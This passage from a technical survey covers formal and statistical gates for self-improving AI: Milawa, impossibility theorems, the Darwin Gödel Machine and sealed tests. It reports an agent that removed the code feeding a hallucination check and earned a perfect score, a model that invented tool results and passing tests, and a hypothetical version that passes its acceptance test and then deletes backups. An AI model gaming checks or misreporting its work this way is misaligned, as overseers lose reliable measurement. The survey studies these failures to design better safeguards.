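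Davis and Myreen (2015) report in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* that the proof that Level 2 is faithful to Level 1 contains 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. About 80% of those definitions and theorems are general groundwork. The totals for all levels are 2,081 definitions, 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes.

Davis first hoped to verify the whole prover with a single Level 1 proof, but it was too large to construct. Using the higher levels made the work feasible. The table shows the size of one proof, about how the prover evaluates expressions, when he built it at different levels. Sizes are in millions of conses, the ordered pairs from which Lisp programs build their data.

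| Level | Size (million conses) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ran out of memory | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 6 | 426 | 46 minutes |
| 8 | 171 | 24 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | under 3 minutes |

Davis checked the full sequence on four computers with several versions of Lisp, in case a fault in one of them let a bad proof through. Of the 18 combinations he reports, 11 finished, taking from 19 hours to 13 days. The others crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof. He also released the proof files so other people could check them.

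Davis designed every level of Milawa, so it is not an AI system that thought of its own improvements. The main programming and proving took him about two and a half years. He did use the finished Level 11 prover to find the proofs of its own fidelity before anyone had reason to trust it. This was safe because a lower-level checker then checked each proof.

### Why Löb's theorem does not block the switch

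Löb's theorem restricts proofs that a provable statement is true. Fidelity is a different kind of claim. It links one sort of provability to another:

- trust in truth: □φ → φ
- fidelity: if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then □φ

In both lines, □φ means that φ has a Level 1 proof. Fidelity is a claim about converting one collection of symbols into another, not about whether φ is true, and Milawa can prove it with ordinary mathematics.

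The Level 1 proof must exist, but Milawa never has to produce it, as J Strother Moore, who supervised the doctorate, stresses. In *Milawa*, a summary of the work, Moore adds that the trusted checker could check such a proof "resource constraints aside". The Level 1 version of the proof in the table could not be checked in practice because it did not fit in the computer's memory.

Milawa also avoids the loss of strength that occurs when each successor must use a weaker theory than the last. Davis made the higher levels accept lower-level steps too, and fidelity guarantees that they prove nothing that Level 1 could not. All 11 levels can therefore prove the same statements in principle, but the higher ones do it with shorter proofs. The drawback is that Milawa never gains a stronger logic. A successor that needed a new axiom would fail the fidelity test unless the axiom was already provable.

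Milawa also has less to prove than the agents of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do. Before the file agent may build a successor, it has to prove a claim about the world, that the backups will survive. Milawa has to prove only that anything its new checker accepts can also be proved under the old rules, and its programmers wrote it to switch once it has that proof. If the file agent replaced its checker in the same way, it would know that whenever the new checker accepts a proof that an action is safe, a proof under the old rules exists too. It still could not prove that every such action is safe. For that last step, its overseers would have to decide for themselves that the original rules lead only to true conclusions.

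### From the logic down to the machine code

For Milawa, Davis originally supplied the last step as a written argument that the logic is sound, which readers could check in the usual way. He and Magnus Myreen later replaced it with a machine-checked proof in HOL4. Myreen and Davis, in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, announced the result in 2014, and the longer paper of 2015 has the same title. Their proof has three parts:

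- Milawa's logic is sound, so it proves only true statements;
- the 1,700 lines of Lisp that make up Milawa's core, or kernel, follow that logic;
- Jitawa, a Lisp system that they wrote for the purpose, runs the kernel correctly on an x86 processor.

Together these show that the kernel, when it runs on Jitawa, can prove only true statements, however anyone uses the switch command. Milawa could not have proved this about itself, so Davis and Myreen needed the stronger logic of HOL4, just as an agent that reasons in T₁₀ can trust the proofs of one that reasons in T₉. Their proof assumes that HOL4's own logic is sound, and Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume that a large cardinal exists to prove that soundness inside HOL4.

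The third part of the proof addresses a risk for any program that replaces itself. The fidelity proof is about the new checker as a mathematical function, but after a switch the computer runs a compiled program. If the compiler made a mistake, Milawa would be relying on a checker that nobody had verified. Jitawa compiles each new function while Milawa is running, and the HOL4 proof covers that compiler. The extra assurance makes Milawa slower. Going through all the levels takes five days on Jitawa, about eight times as long as on a good ordinary Lisp system.

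The trusted base still includes HOL4, the mathematical model of the processor, and the physical computer. About 200 lines of C and 200 lines of assembly code, which set up memory and start Jitawa, are unverified. Davis and Myreen also assume that the functions for reading input and printing output work. Milawa's user interface lets people skip proofs and add any axioms, but it is not part of the trusted base because the kernel checks its output.

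This proof does not show that a new checker is an improvement. Davis and Myreen note that a checker that rejected every proof would be safe to install. The evidence that the higher levels are better comes from measurements like those in the table, and the gain depends on the proof. Level 6, for example, greatly shortens proofs that split into many cases but does little for proofs that consist mainly of simplifying formulas.

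Like any proof checker, Milawa also cannot tell whether a definition matches what its user had in mind.

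## What an automatic acceptance test can guarantee: impossibility results of 2026

Milawa's switch command only has to check a proof, because users must supply one with every new checker. Most self-modifying agents would propose a change without a proof, so the gate would have to determine whether the change is an improvement. Moser and colleagues proved that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete if it has to handle every possible proposal. They also found limits that make such a gate possible, but showed that an agent can still get worse within them. Their paper is a preprint and names no journal or conference that has reviewed it.

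### A candidate that does badly if accepted

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a single program that includes its model, prompts and code. The gate V takes the current program p and a candidate q, and must always halt with a verdict. But the agents may run forever, which is one reason their true score J may be uncomputable.

The first theorem uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually halts and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. The candidate q works as follows:

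1. It runs the gate V on the pair (p, q).
2. If V accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If V rejects, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, which is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement and is not complete. Since the gate must either accept or reject q, this diagonal argument shows that it cannot be both sound and complete.

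To run the gate on itself, q needs access to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, which Zhang and colleagues also used in their model of self-improving AI, guarantees that such a program exists. For the file agent, q would be a new version that carries a copy of the company's acceptance test. It runs the test on itself, deletes the backups if it would pass, and works perfectly if it would fail.

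The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that at least one program scores higher than another. This includes more realistic scores, such as success rates on a benchmark and expected rewards in an environment.

Moser and colleagues concede that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Scores higher than p" is a property of this kind. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, which a gate can easily check. Moser and colleagues claim no new mathematical techniques, but their proof supplies, for any given gate, a specific candidate that defeats it, and they use the same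 construction to study other kinds of gate.

### Search, randomness, secrecy and memory

The second theorem also rules out a search program that returns one improvement whenever its list of proposals contains one, even if the program can read the code that generates the proposals. Such a program might have been enough for an agent that doesn't need a verdict on every candidate.

The proof uses a list whose first entry, q, runs the search program and checks what it returns. If the search returns q, then q outputs 0, and otherwise q outputs 1. Every other entry is a copy of p. A search that returns q has therefore selected a program that scores 0. A search that returns a copy of p has not found an improvement, and a search that returns nothing has missed q, which scores 1.

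Randomness does not avoid this limit. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the wrong verdict on every pair with probability at most 1/3. Because the gate always halts, another program could compute the exact probability of acceptance by trying every possible sequence of tosses. If that program accepted exactly when the probability was at least 1/2, it would be a sound and complete deterministic gate, which the first theorem rules out.

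Keeping the gate's code secret could prevent an agent from building q, but q would still exist, so the gate would have no guarantee that covers every proposal. An agent that sees which of its proposals the gate accepts may also learn to predict the gate. Giving the gate a memory only changes which proposal defeats it, because at any moment the gate behaves like a fixed program with its current memory built in. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person.

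### What a time limit restores

The impossibility disappears if designers limit in advance how long each program may run, how long the agent may take to generate each proposal, and how many proposals the gate will consider. Each program may run for at most T steps, and its bounded score is 1 if it outputs 1 within that limit and 0 otherwise.

The gate runs p and then each proposal for up to T steps, and returns the first proposal whose bounded score is higher than p's. The third theorem states that this search is sound and that it finds an improvement whenever the agent proposes one in time. The limits can vary between programs, as long as the gate can calculate them beforehand.

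The self-referential candidate q no longer works because it has to run the whole search inside itself. The search can spend T steps on each proposal, so it takes more than T steps in total, and q runs out of time before it outputs anything. Its bounded score is therefore 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

Moser and colleagues extend this result to agents that act in an environment. They assume a finite set of actions and observations, a fixed number of moves, a time limit for each move, and probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. The gate can then calculate the expected reward by following every possible course of events. This is often possible only in principle, because 10 possible observations at each of 20 moves could produce 10²⁰ courses of events.

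A July preprint, *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), describes a working gate that relies on finite checking. Its developers proved five acceptance invariants by enumerating all the cases in a small model. The model covers how the system's parts coordinate but leaves out its learned scoring function. The developers measured the system's improvement separately, in one run on real hardware, and all their figures come from their own test suite.

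Moser and colleagues also provide Lean versions of their first three theorems, so a computer can check those proofs. The Lean versions do not cover their results on randomised gates, environments or repeated updates, which readers have to check for themselves.

### How accepted updates can make an agent worse

A gate can be sound and complete for a bounded score and still let an agent deteriorate. Suppose the file agent has ten nightly tasks. Its true score is the number it completes correctly, however long they take, but the benchmark stops each task after one minute. The original version completes all ten but takes slightly over a minute on each, so its benchmark score is 0.

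Each update then makes one task fast and breaks another:

| Accepted updates | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because the bounded score rises every time, from 0 to 5, while the true score falls from 10 to 5. A rule that no task may get worse would not prevent this, because the benchmark had already counted the slow tasks as failures before the updates broke them. None of these versions runs the gate or tries to deceive it.

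With a two-minute limit, the original version would score 10 and the first update only 9, so the gate would reject the update. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the agent adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

### Why a gate that demands proofs misses improvements

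A gate can also require a proof that each change is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does. If its proof system is sound, the gate is sound too, and it needs no time limit on the agent's behaviour. But Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many true improvements.

To see why, suppose every true improvement under the simple score had a proof that the gate would accept. A computer could then generate all possible proofs one after another and list every improvement. Let q be a program that outputs 1. The list would eventually include the pair (p, q) for every program p that never outputs 1.

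Anyone could then find out whether a program ever outputs 1 by running it while watching the list, since one or the other would eventually give the answer. But Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can answer this question for every program, so some improvements must lack an acceptable proof. The gate must miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, designers could add those as special cases and the contradiction would return.

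With this score, the hard part is proving that the old program, p, fails. If the new program, q, outputs 1, a record of its run proves it, but if p runs forever, there may be no proof that it never outputs 1. If p halts with the wrong output, every improvement on it has a proof. This is consistent with the first theorem because the gate now receives a proof with each candidate and doesn't have to decide without one. For a score that requires correct behaviour on every input, proving that the new program succeeds can be just as hard.

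The result does not show how much a proof requirement would limit useful improvement in practice. The infinitely many improvements that the gate misses might include very few that anyone would want.

### Finite risk and endless improvement

Arsenios Scrivens takes a statistical approach in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint from March 2026. A system proposes one change to its parameters at each step n. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the proposal if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things of the gate over an endless series of steps:

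Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The total risk must stay finite, so that there is some chance of never accepting an unsafe change. If δₙ is 0.1/n², for example, a gate with independent errors has about an 84% chance of never accepting an unsafe change, even if every proposal is unsafe. With a constant error rate, however small, the gate would be certain to accept one eventually. The other condition requires the expected number of accepted safe changes to grow without limit, which rules out a gate that gradually stops accepting anything. Scrivens calls these acceptances improvements, but the condition counts every safe change, including those that don't improve the system.

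The main theorem concerns gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe from their measurable features. It rests on four assumptions:

- Safe and unsafe changes overlap, so no set of features occurs only among safe ones.
- The distributions of safe and unsafe proposals stay the same over time.
- Parameters vary continuously.
- The risk δₙ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ, for some constant c and some p greater than 1.

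Under these assumptions, TPRₙ is at most C × δₙ^β, where C is a constant and β is less than 1. The gate therefore cannot reduce its risk without limiting how many safe changes it accepts. If β is 2/3, for instance, making δₙ 1,000 times smaller makes the upper limit on TPRₙ 100 times smaller. If the risk falls as 1/n², that limit falls as 1/n^(4/3), and its sum over all n is finite. The theorem shows that some choice of β always makes this sum finite, so no gate of this kind can meet both conditions.

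The proof does not cover risks that fall more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), and Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible classifier might then meet both conditions. A separate theorem limits what a classifier can achieve in a finite number of steps. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. Over a million steps with a total risk of 1, the best classifier would accept about 87 safe changes on average. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a gate that verifies changes, assuming it accepts half the safe ones.

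### A gate that verifies a whole region

Scrivens's verifying gate starts from a system that has already passed a thorough safety check. Suppose a robot's controller has completed a fixed set of simulated routes while staying at least a distance m from every obstacle. Suppose also that changing its parameters by a distance x moves the robot's path by at most L × x. Then every controller whose parameters are within a distance m/L of the original's also avoids the obstacles on those routes. The gate accepts any controller inside this region, called a ball, and rejects all others without running a simulation.

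This is also a yes-or-no rule based on the parameters, but the theorem about classifiers does not rule it out, because the ball contains no unsafe controllers and the theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap. For the same reason, the theorem would not rule out a learned classifier that accepted only controllers inside the ball. The important difference between the gates is whether anyone has established that a region is entirely safe.

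*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), another single-author preprint, tested the idea on a controller with 240 parameters. A margin of 0.326 and an estimated L of 44.57 gave a radius of 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 small random changes in the test, and none was unsafe. When the changes were about 30 times larger, the size used to test the classifiers, the gate accepted none.

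All 18 classifiers in the study failed Scrivens's two conditions. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, and another ended up rejecting every change. Many had a roughly constant error rate, which automatically violates the finite-risk condition. Their failure is therefore weak evidence for the theorem, which is about gates designed to reduce their risk over time.

The guarantee for the ball depends on L. Scrivens calculated provable values of L for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but using them made the region much smaller. For a controller with 240 parameters, the radius fell from 0.026 with an estimated L to 0.002 with a proved one. To move beyond the first ball, the system checks its best new version and draws another ball around it. Ten rounds of this improved one controller's performance by about 10%. In a harder test with a robot arm and obstacles, one run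 out of five accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks, which means the margin or L was wrong for at least one ball.

The evidence for language models is weaker. Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, using ten adversarial prompts as the safety check. The gate accepted 158 of 200 training steps because they stayed inside a ball, and the other 42 passed the check. In a second run with 50 prompts, 20 of 49 checks failed, and the final model also failed. The method can only extend a safety check to nearby versions of a model, so if the check misses dangerous behaviour, the gate will accept models with that behaviour.

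### How far the theorems apply to real systems

Scrivens's theorem about classifiers may not apply to most of the agents that people are building now, because it assumes continuous parameters, and agents that edit their own code and prompts make discrete changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* also excludes systems whose designers restrict changes to a region they have already verified, and notes that a classifier may be good enough for a deployment of 100 steps or fewer.

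The first two theorems of Moser and colleagues apply to agents that edit code only if the gate must classify every possible program correctly. A designer can instead give up completeness and reject any change that the gate cannot analyse. Rejecting the self-referential candidate loses nothing useful, since that candidate performs well only if nobody adopts it. A more realistic danger is that an agent learns to recognise the gate's tests and behaves differently during them. The theorems do not show how often this happens.

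*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint from June, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. If self-modification can make some safe programs unsafe, then under a few technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will remain safe after the next change. The preprint also covers checkers that examine a finite set of inputs at each stage. For any such checker, there is a series of versions that pass every check but behave wrongly on all other inputs. This construction requires knowing the inputs in advance, so testers can make it much harder to exploit by choosing inputs at random after the agent has proposed its new version.

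The theorem does not imply Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A problem is undecidable when no single algorithm solves every case, but many individual cases may still have proofs. Milawa, for example, replaced its checker ten times, each time after checking a proof of the new checker's fidelity. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that it is an empirical question whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe without its checker detecting it.

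## The Darwin Gödel Machine: benchmark scores in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI agent are beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, they instead run the changed agent and count the tasks it completes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine develops coding agents, each made of Python code that calls a language model. An agent can rewrite this code, including its prompts and tools, but the model's weights stay the same. The first agent had only two tools, one that ran commands and one that could view or overwrite only entire files.

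### From a failed task to a new agent

The system keeps its working agents in an archive and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the hidden tests for that task, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a new agent.
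4. The system tests the new agent on benchmark tasks.

The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it has solved and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.125 once it has three. An agent that solves 20% and has no offspring has a weight of about 0.05. Weak agents therefore still get a turn occasionally. This turned out to be useful, because the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a version that scored lower than its parent.

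The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. People had checked that each problem was solvable. An agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Because testing is expensive, every new agent first gets 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets another 50. An agent that solves more than 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets 140 more, for a total of 200.

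A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This acceptance gate is not sound for improvement, in Moser and colleagues' terms, and is not meant to be. The claim that the system improves itself rests on the scores of the best agent it finds. The agents cannot change the benchmark, the archive's rules or how the system picks parents.

### What the reported gains establish

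After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The changes included letting the agent replace a specific passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and letting it attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed or changed. They repeated the experiment on Polyglot, a benchmark of shorter tasks in several programming languages, with these results on 50 tasks:

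| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent did better on the 50 tasks (38.0%), probably in part because the system had selected it for doing well on them.

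Even without selection, a score on a limited number of tasks is uncertain. If an agent solves a share p of n randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 50%, this is about 6.5 percentage points for 60 tasks and 3.5 for 200. A 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 50% on 200 tasks is compatible with a true rate between about 43% and 57%. The first 60 tasks all come from two projects, Django and Sphinx, so the tasks were not a random sample.

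A gain of 30 points is much too large to be sampling error. The scores are good evidence that the best agent solves such tasks more often than the first one did, but weaker evidence about why. The full system beat the version with a fixed editor by 11 points, which is about 2.2 standard errors if both scores come from 200 tasks. But this calculation covers only chance variation across tasks, and another run of either version could have found different edits. A SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and the comparison uses one run of each version. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for the other versions.

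The model that diagnoses failures has access to the hidden tests, so it could propose edits that contain the answers. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they inspected the logs and code. Tasks that played no part in the selection provide better evidence. The best SWE-bench agent raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, but the best Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. The gain also depends on the model inside the agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks and the first agent solved 19.0%. With the same newer model in the Polyglot agents, the score on that benchmark rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

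These results date from 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced both Claude models several times. Later in 2025, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 61.4% on all 500 tasks for a similar system using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. That system's first agent already scored 53.2%, so the two systems' final scores do not show which is better at improving agents. In a direct comparison on 60 Django and Sphinx tasks, both systems started from the same agent, which solved 40%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor hours compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

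Wang and colleagues also tested their best agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, none of which they had used for development. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the first agent. This gain of about 5 points, or 11 tasks, is smaller than the 8-point gain on the development tasks.

### Whether better coders make better changes to themselves

In its announcement *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, takes better performance on coding tasks to mean that the system has also become better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption. It is plausible, since editing an agent's code is a coding task, but a benchmark score does not measure the system's ability to improve itself.

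Wang and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was between 0.29 and 0.41, depending on the benchmark and on how they weighted the agents. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that made little progress, while some mediocre ones had descendants that did well.

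The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent by pooling its results with those of all its descendants. This estimate correlated with the best descendant's score at between 0.51 and 0.87, even though Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing that descendant. The comparison somewhat favours the pooled estimate, because it uses results that are available only after an agent has produced descendants.

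Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing exactly how well each family will eventually do would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent's performance counts. Their actual system can only estimate how well each family will do, so no accepted change is guaranteed to be an improvement.

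Rong He's *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (October 2026) examined individual edits using the logs that Zhang and colleagues had released. The system usually picked a task at random from those the parent agent had failed, then diagnosed that failure. If the diagnosis steered the edit towards fixing that failure, the new agent should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent had failed.

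In 145 edits from six runs, the new agent solved the chosen task 12 times (8.3%), while chance alone would have produced about 16. It solved the other tasks 11.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an 8-percentage-point advantage, so a large effect is unlikely, but it could have missed a small one.

The feedback can still be useful, because the prompt asked for general improvements, and an edit that removes a cause shared by every failure helps with all of them equally. Early in the SWE-bench run, for example, three different failures led to the same proposal to let agents edit a range of lines instead of a whole file. The agent that carries out a proposal also never sees the failure that led to it.

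A typical edit in the SWE-bench run fixed about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6, for an average gain of 1.1 points. Selecting among such edits can make the best score rise. Rong He simulated the system using the same rules for picking parents, but with edits that were as likely to hurt as to help and had an average effect of zero. In half of the simulated runs, the best agent reached at least 51%, close to the 50% in the real run. The simulation used measurements from the real runs, so it shows that selection would have been enough to produce the result, but it doesn't rule out other contributing factors.

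The simulation also makes the comparison between the full system and the fixed editor look less certain. In 90% of simulated runs, the full system's best score was between 37% and 65%, and the fixed editor's was between 31% and 59%. Both real scores, 50% and 39%, fall within both ranges.

The two setups differed more clearly in how often an edit produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49% of edits produced one when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the first agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%. Self-editing therefore gave the system more candidates to choose from. But higher-scoring agents did not make edits that raised the score by more, so the logs do not support the stronger claim that each improvement makes the next one larger.

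Directing an edit at a known failure does not guarantee an overall improvement either. In a separate experiment, a small open model revised its own instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong and the correct answer. The revised instructions fixed that question 52% of the time, compared with 27% for the model's other failed questions. But the average score across all 180 questions fell by 19 points. Many revisions rewrote a line that controlled the length and format of answers, and more than half of the new failures ran out of space or used the wrong format.

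### A perfect score that hid the problem

Benchmark scores also become unreliable when an agent changes how its overseers measure them. This happened in an experiment that Zhang and colleagues ran to fix a fault in their own agents. The fault was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when its input became very long, sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when none had run. According to Sakana AI, such logs became part of the model's later input, and the model then treated the invented results as real.

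Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds with the new aim of stopping agents from inventing tool results. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log without invented results and up to one more for using tools every time it called the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

To detect invented results, the agent's code added markers to its record whenever it used a tool. A function then checked the model's own text for these markers, because finding them there would mean the model was imitating a tool's output. The agents had instructions not to change the markers.

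Agent 96 scored 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting reports of tool use when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it still had the original problem. The second edit had changed the format for recording tool use and removed the code that added the markers, so the checking function had nothing to detect.

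Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising a proxy score without doing what it was meant to measure. There is no evidence in the record that the model intended to deceive anyone. The comments in the new code describe the edit as a switch to a structured format, and a reader who did not know what the markers were for could take it for ordinary tidying. Whatever the intent, a gate based only on scores would have ranked agent 114 above agent 96, which had made real progress.

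Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents while the agents edited their code. They found more frequent objective hacking without this precaution, but they give no rates. Agent 114 shows that hiding the functions was not enough, because the agents could still edit the code that produced the evidence. People noticed the problem because the archive records every change, so they could read the edit behind the perfect score. That would be harder with thousands of edits. In a safer design, software that the agent cannot modify would write the markers.

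### Agents that write their own tests

An agent that writes its own tests can get a misleading score without tampering with anything. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, a preprint from July 2026, studied this with seven language models and five Atari games. Each model wrote a program to play a game, along with tests for that program, and revised both over ten rounds. The researchers measured the program's real performance in games that the model never saw and that behaved slightly differently, for instance by sometimes repeating the player's previous move.

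In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but in 15 of them it played worse than a program that makes random moves. GPT-5.5's Pong program got a perfect score on the model's own tests but lost every game 21–0.

The researchers conclude that weaker and stronger agents fail differently. Weaker ones tend to find a useful strategy and then overwrite it, while their easy tests keep passing. Stronger ones keep their strategies better, but their tests don't represent the conditions in which the program will be used. The published scores only partly support this distinction. In one set of Breakout runs, GPT-5.5's program ended 9.5 points below its best score, a larger loss than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 5.8 or MiniMax-M2.7's 2.3.

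Stricter rules for the agents' own tests did not solve the problem. One rule allowed agents only to make their tests harder, but a harder test can still check the wrong thing. Another required each new program to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, each rule led to worse results than no rule for four of the six models tested.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason why a gate may need outside evidence. Let α be the probability that the gate rejects a harmless change and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. If the gate uses only evidence that the agent can see, then

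α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different that evidence looks for harmless and harmful changes, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 40% or more. The result does not say how large TV is for a real agent.

The researchers' solution is a sealed test that runs the current program and the proposed one in hidden games. The gate accepts the change if c ≥ b − δ, where b is the current program's average score, c is the proposed program's average score, and δ is a small tolerance. The agent receives only the gate's decision. After a rejection, the system restores both the earlier program and its tests.

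On Breakout, the sealed test improved the average final score for all six models, for example from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini-3-Flash and from 7.4 to 15.2 for GPT-5.5. Across 12 other combinations of model and game, it raised the score in nine, left it unchanged in two and lowered it slightly in one. These averages come from at most three runs each, and some varied widely. When the researchers showed agents the hidden test's scores, results were worse for five of the six models and no better for the sixth.

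It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from using an outside test and how much from just rejecting some changes. In a smaller experiment with equal numbers of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 without a gate and 15.4 with the sealed test. A gate that used the agents' own tests and restored the earlier version after a rejection reached 13.9, which is most of the gain. In the main Breakout experiment, however, the sealed test did more than twice as well as that gate for four of the five models that completed both.

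A sealed test can protect a good strategy, but the model still has to find one. Two models' Pong programs still lost every game 21–0. The test can also let a harmful change through, because hidden games are only another proxy for real use. In one run, a new program passed because it raised the hidden-game score from 12.7 to 14.2, even though real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

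## The Statistical Gödel Machine: accepting changes within an error budget

A useless change can outscore the old version by luck, even on a test that the agent has never seen. Requiring strong evidence makes accepting any one useless change unlikely, but the risks add up when a self-modifying agent proposes hundreds of changes. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) proposes limiting the chance of accepting even one useless change over the system's lifetime. It keeps the Gödel machine's rule that every change needs a certificate, but the certificate is a statistical test instead of a proof.

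### One error budget for all the tests

The gate runs the candidate and the current version, called the incumbent, on the same tasks. Each version scores between 0 and 1 on each task, so the candidate's score minus the incumbent's lies between −1 and 1. The candidate is an improvement if the average difference over the whole population of tasks is above zero.

The designers choose a total error budget δ, such as 5%. Test k gets a share αₖ, and the shares add up to at most δ. If a candidate is not an improvement, its probability of passing test k is at most αₖ.

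The main theorem states that the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is then at most δ. The proof uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. Let Bₖ be the event that candidate k is not an improvement but the gate accepts it. Then

P(B₁ or B₂ or …) ≤ P(B₁) + P(B₂) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ

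The tests do not have to be independent of each other. This matters for self-improvement, because each accepted change influences what the agent proposes next. But several conditions must hold:

- The score and the mix of tasks stay the same throughout.
- Each test keeps to its error rate whatever happened in earlier tests. One way to ensure this is to freeze the candidate first and then draw fresh tasks at random.
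- The system sets each share before it sees any results, and a test that fails or breaks off still uses up its share.
- The system installs exactly the version that the gate tested.
- The agent cannot alter the scoring code, the test data or the record of the budget.

The fourth condition is easy to break when an agent changes how it trains a model. A certificate for one trained model does not cover the training method, because another run of the method would produce a different model.

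If all the conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change raises the true score. The theorem does not guarantee that the gate will ever accept a change.

### What the certified score leaves out

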